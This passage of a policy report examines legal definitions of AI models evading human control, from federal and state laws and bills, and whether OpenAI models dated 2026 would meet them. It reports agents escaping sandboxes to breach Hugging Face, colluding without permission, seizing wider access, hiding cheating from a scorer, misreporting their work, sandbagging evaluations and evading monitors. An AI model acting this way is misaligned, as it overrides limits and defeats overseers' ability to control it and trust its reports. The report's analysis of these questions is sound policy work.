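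The changes around the clause would have greatly widened its reach. Biden's definition required a model to have broad training data, tens of billions of parameters and wide uses. McCaul's bill had none of these conditions, so a small model could qualify if it performed well enough at a dangerous task. The bill also replaced "easily modified" with "foreseeably modified", which could include changes that were difficult but predictable. A system could also qualify by resembling models in which dangerous abilities had "emerged unexpectedly".

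The bill would also have let the president require a Commerce Department license to export a covered system, or for Americans to do other work that might support its development or use, whereas Biden's order had only required companies to provide information. Under the bill, a company whose model could deceive its overseers might have needed a license before sending the weights to a data center abroad.

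The bill's definition was temporary. Commerce would have had a year to write a permanent one by regulation, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and could have dropped the evasion clause. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–3, as WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee* reported, but it did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025. McCaul defended the bill as a way to keep military-grade AI from China. That purpose has little to do with models escaping human control, so the drafters may have copied the list because the government was already using it.

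### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The closest equivalent now in force is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

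This wording settles two of the main disputes about the federal clause by specifying that the model does the evading and that the control belongs to its developer or user. It leaves out deception and obfuscation, so it would also cover a model that escaped openly. But its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is much more specific than the "serious risk" in Biden's order and probably harder to meet.

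SB 53 also includes deception in its list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The list covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", which is more direct than anything in Biden's reporting requirements. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer whose red team caught a model lying in such a test would have no incident to report, even though Biden's order required developers to report red-team results.

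SB 53 kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and specified that later training, such as fine-tuning, counts toward the total, a question the 2024 federal proposal had left open. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the risk that a model used internally will evade the developer's oversight, which Trump's rules for government buyers do not address.

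New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered severe harm from models that committed crimes with "no meaningful human intervention", whether or not they deceived anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely adopts California's definitions, including the one on evading a developer's or user's control.

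Neither state copied the federal clause. SB 53's words "evading" and "control" also appear in the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, but they are ordinary words for this danger, and SB 53 has no phrase as distinctive as the order's "through means of deception or obfuscation". It is much clearer that New York drew on California's law than that California drew on Biden's order.

### Loss of control in Congress in 2026

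In 2026, members of Congress proposed several measures addressing the same danger, mostly in wording different from the clause's. The table compares these measures with the ENFORCE Act and the state laws.

| Measure | Language on control or deception | Relation to the evasion clause | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act, 2024 | The full evasion clause | Copied | Passed committee, not enacted |
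| California's SB 53, 2025 | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Shared idea | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Follows California | Shared idea | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Sherman amendment, June 2026 | "widespread loss of human oversight or control" | Shared idea | Offered in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Shutdown in loss-of-control scenarios | Shared idea | Introduced in the House |
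| S. 4656 | "evasion of safeguards, deceptive behavior" | Shared idea | Introduced in the Senate |
| Anthropic's draft, November 2026 | A model escaping its developer's control | Shared idea | Private draft |

Representative Brad Sherman's amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, is the new proposal closest to the federal clause, because it mentions both oversight and control and later refers to "verifiable deception". But it would also cover systems with signs of self-awareness or ambition, which would be even harder to test for than deception. The Senate bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, lists deceptive behavior as one concern alongside security flaws and increased hacking ability, whereas the clause treated deception as a way of escaping control.

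The AI Kill Switch Act would require more of developers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Companies with the most advanced models would have to keep the technical ability to shut them down or slow them, according to Kit Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to do so if a loss of control threatened catastrophic harm, according to Forkast. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records investigators need.

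Lieu said that AI systems could "even resist human intervention" and that the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut them down. His bill covers what happens after a model has escaped control, while Biden's definition was meant to identify models that might escape it. A shutdown power is of little use if nobody has noticed that a model is deceiving people. The bill could also conflict with Trump's rules for military AI, which are meant to prevent companies from disabling systems that troops rely on, although the two could coexist if the government had to approve any shutdown.

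Anthropic, which had to suspend a model earlier in the year, wrote its own proposal. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), published on November 5, the company shared with members of Congress a draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control.

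These three grounds closely match the three examples in Biden's definition, except that they include only biological weapons where the definition lists several kinds. The resemblance probably came through California's laws, from which the draft borrows language. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger of one of these kinds to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

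The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including the parts of SB 53 that deal with deception. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model, so the government would then have to go to court to repeat the 2026 suspension.

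## Would AI models of 2026 meet the clause's description?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on September 3, 2026, would almost certainly have counted as a dual-use foundation model because of its skill at cyberattacks. It probably matches the evasion clause too. The best evidence is OpenAI's finding that Astra could escape its monitoring in tests designed to make it try. Other OpenAI models broke rules unprompted, but mostly without deceiving the people in charge.

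### What changed after 2024

In July 2024, NTIA called evasion of human control an "as-yet speculative" risk, partly because AI agents could not do complex or open-ended tasks on their own. That reason no longer holds. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed these actions, and a research model that the company had never meant to release was mainly responsible.

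METR, an organization that tests AI models' abilities, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They found that about 1,200 agents had worked together over several days without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

NTIA had also expected that a harmful loss of control would require broader permissions than people then gave AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with narrow permissions obtained wider access for themselves. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

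In September, OpenAI also said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It then shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after that model did badly in internal safety tests. All this evidence comes from one company's models, so it does not show how Google's or xAI's would fare.

### Size, breadth and serious risk

OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of parameters in any of these models. It describes the July research model only as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the definition requires only tens of billions of parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3 already had more than that in 2020. It seems unlikely that a flagship model of 2026 would be smaller, though developers have learned to make small models more capable.

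Astra easily meets the condition on breadth. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists leading results in computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. These are OpenAI's own claims, but a model could fall well short of them and still be applicable "across a wide range of contexts". Less is known about the research model, but OpenAI had trained it on more than hacking, including a task to recreate a piece of software.

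OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of serious risk from Astra. It rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This closely resembles the definition's second example, on automated cyberattacks, so Astra would qualify even without the evasion clause.

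The harm from the Hugging Face break-in was more limited. The agents obtained passwords and other credentials, control of some servers and a small amount of private data, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. But the definition depends on the risk a task poses, not on the damage already done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system and targeted a website of the Commerce Department, which had collected the reports under Biden's order.

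### Could someone easily modify these models?

OpenAI ran the July tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same kind of test. That reduction would not have exempted the models under the safeguards sentence. Removing those instructions does not modify the model, so the model already "exhibits" whatever it does without them.

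For Astra, too, the words "easily modified" matter little. OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, and it sometimes succeeded.

They could matter more for a model with the necessary skills but no tendency to use them against its overseers. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents became more common during one training run, so training can strengthen such a tendency even when nobody intends it. But that was a large run by a developer with full access to the weights, and it cost far more than the few hundred dollars that Scharre of CNAS had in mind when he explained the phrase in 2023.

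### Did the models deceive anyone in charge of them?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face evaded human control in an obvious sense, but mainly by exploiting software flaws. The clause covers evasion only "through means of deception or obfuscation", so the attack is a better example of the second danger in the definition, offensive cyber operations, than of the third.

According to Greenblatt, the agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated program that scored the tests, but they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Whether fooling a scoring program counts as evading human oversight is debatable. The program is not a person, but people rely on its scores to decide how capable a model is and which safeguards it needs.

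Section 3(k) doesn't require malice. OpenAI's defenders say the agents meant no harm, but that is relevant to blame, not to whether the models meet the clause's description. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI said the models were only trying to solve the problem it had set them.

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to meeting the clause's description. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Giving a false account to the person who assigned the work is deception aimed at oversight, unless it was an honest mistake.

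The other problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it exceeded its authority. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. A model that does this openly disobeys its user without deceiving anyone. The news reports give no figures for either problem, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described them mildly, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model was good at deceiving people or just did it often.

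GPT-6 Astra matches the description most clearly. OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage it had been asked to attempt.

### Is that a high level of performance?

OpenAI stresses that these findings came largely from adversarial tests, in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. That comparison would be less reassuring if the flags depended on the kind of monitoring Astra is better at escaping.

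Good behavior is a reason to worry less about Astra in ordinary use, but it does not exclude the model from a definition based on ability. A model that explained how to make a nerve agent only when asked would still have the knowledge. The drafters also expected evidence from hostile testing. The order's definition of red-teaming, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), refers to teams that "adopt adversarial methods" to find flaws.

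Some of the evidence came from ordinary tests. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, which distinguishes tests that push Astra to hide from tests that do not. OpenAI's standard tests also showed a decline in how much Astra's chain of thought, its written reasoning, revealed about misbehavior. The card calls this a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

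However, a model whose reasoning reveals less is not necessarily concealing anything, so calling this "obfuscation" might stretch the word to cover most large models. The same problem applies to the criticism of Astra's design in Fortune (2026). Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend one of Astra's techniques, looped Transformers, until people could not follow their models' reasoning at all. Such models would be much harder to oversee, but they would match the clause only if they or their users used the obscurity to avoid control.

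The word "sometimes" is a bigger problem for the case that Astra qualifies. The order doesn't set a required success rate, and OpenAI's overview doesn't give the rate for the sabotage tests. OpenAI also thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. But companies use monitors to check enormous numbers of actions, so a model that evaded them only occasionally could still do something serious. An official with OpenAI's full results could reasonably have decided that Astra performed at a high level, with the finding on deliberate underperformance as the strongest reason.

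The case is weaker for the July research model. OpenAI's tests were partly at fault, because none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. A model stuck on an impossible task, with a huge budget for reasoning, may behave in ways it would not elsewhere. The agents also hid their activity poorly. They had already caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services, and the company believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was not running such monitors on those tests.

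A single event would be weak evidence of a high level of performance. Later disclosures show that the break-in was not unique, but most of them concern other break-ins, and they provide little evidence that OpenAI's agents are good at deceiving people who are watching them.

### What would officials have learned from a report?

Biden's order would have applied to these models most clearly if their training used more than 10^26 operations, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of operations. The table compares what OpenAI disclosed with what the order's interim rules would have required, on the assumption that the models' training exceeded that threshold.

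| Information | When OpenAI made it public | Required under the 2023 order? |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the July research model | By August 26, 2026 | Yes, including plans |
| Agents' unauthorized communication and internet access, which staff noticed in late May | Partly in an earlier talk at the Black Hat security conference, more fully on August 26 | Not clearly |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 21 | Probably in part, as a result of a cyber test |
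| Astra's ability to escape monitoring | September 3 | Not clearly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its work | September 28 | Not clearly |

The main benefit would have been that officials could have learned of the research model before July, because developers had to report models in training whether or not they planned to release them. Trump's 2026 order is less useful here because the voluntary access it provides for comes before a release, and OpenAI had no release planned.

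Advance knowledge might have been useful on July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had gone to law enforcement, but the model behind the intrusion was still unknown. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If BIS had held a list of developers testing unreleased models for hacking skills, and had been able to share it, investigators would have known which developers to contact.

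A report would have been less likely to reveal the early warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The order did not separately require companies to report incidents, and what staff noticed in May was not a red-team result. OpenAI would have had to describe how it protected its training from "sophisticated threats", but it could have done so by describing the intended protections, without mentioning that its own agents had got past them. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating, so whoever wrote the report might not have known either.

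The quarterly schedule BIS proposed in 2024 would also have been too slow. OpenAI's next notice would have been due on July 15, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. By then, OpenAI had already publicly admitted its role.

On deception, OpenAI volunteered more about Astra than the order's interim list of tests would have required. It also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning for an investigation. But the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the agents had penetrated its systems. BIS could have asked about both, though the public would probably never have seen the answers.
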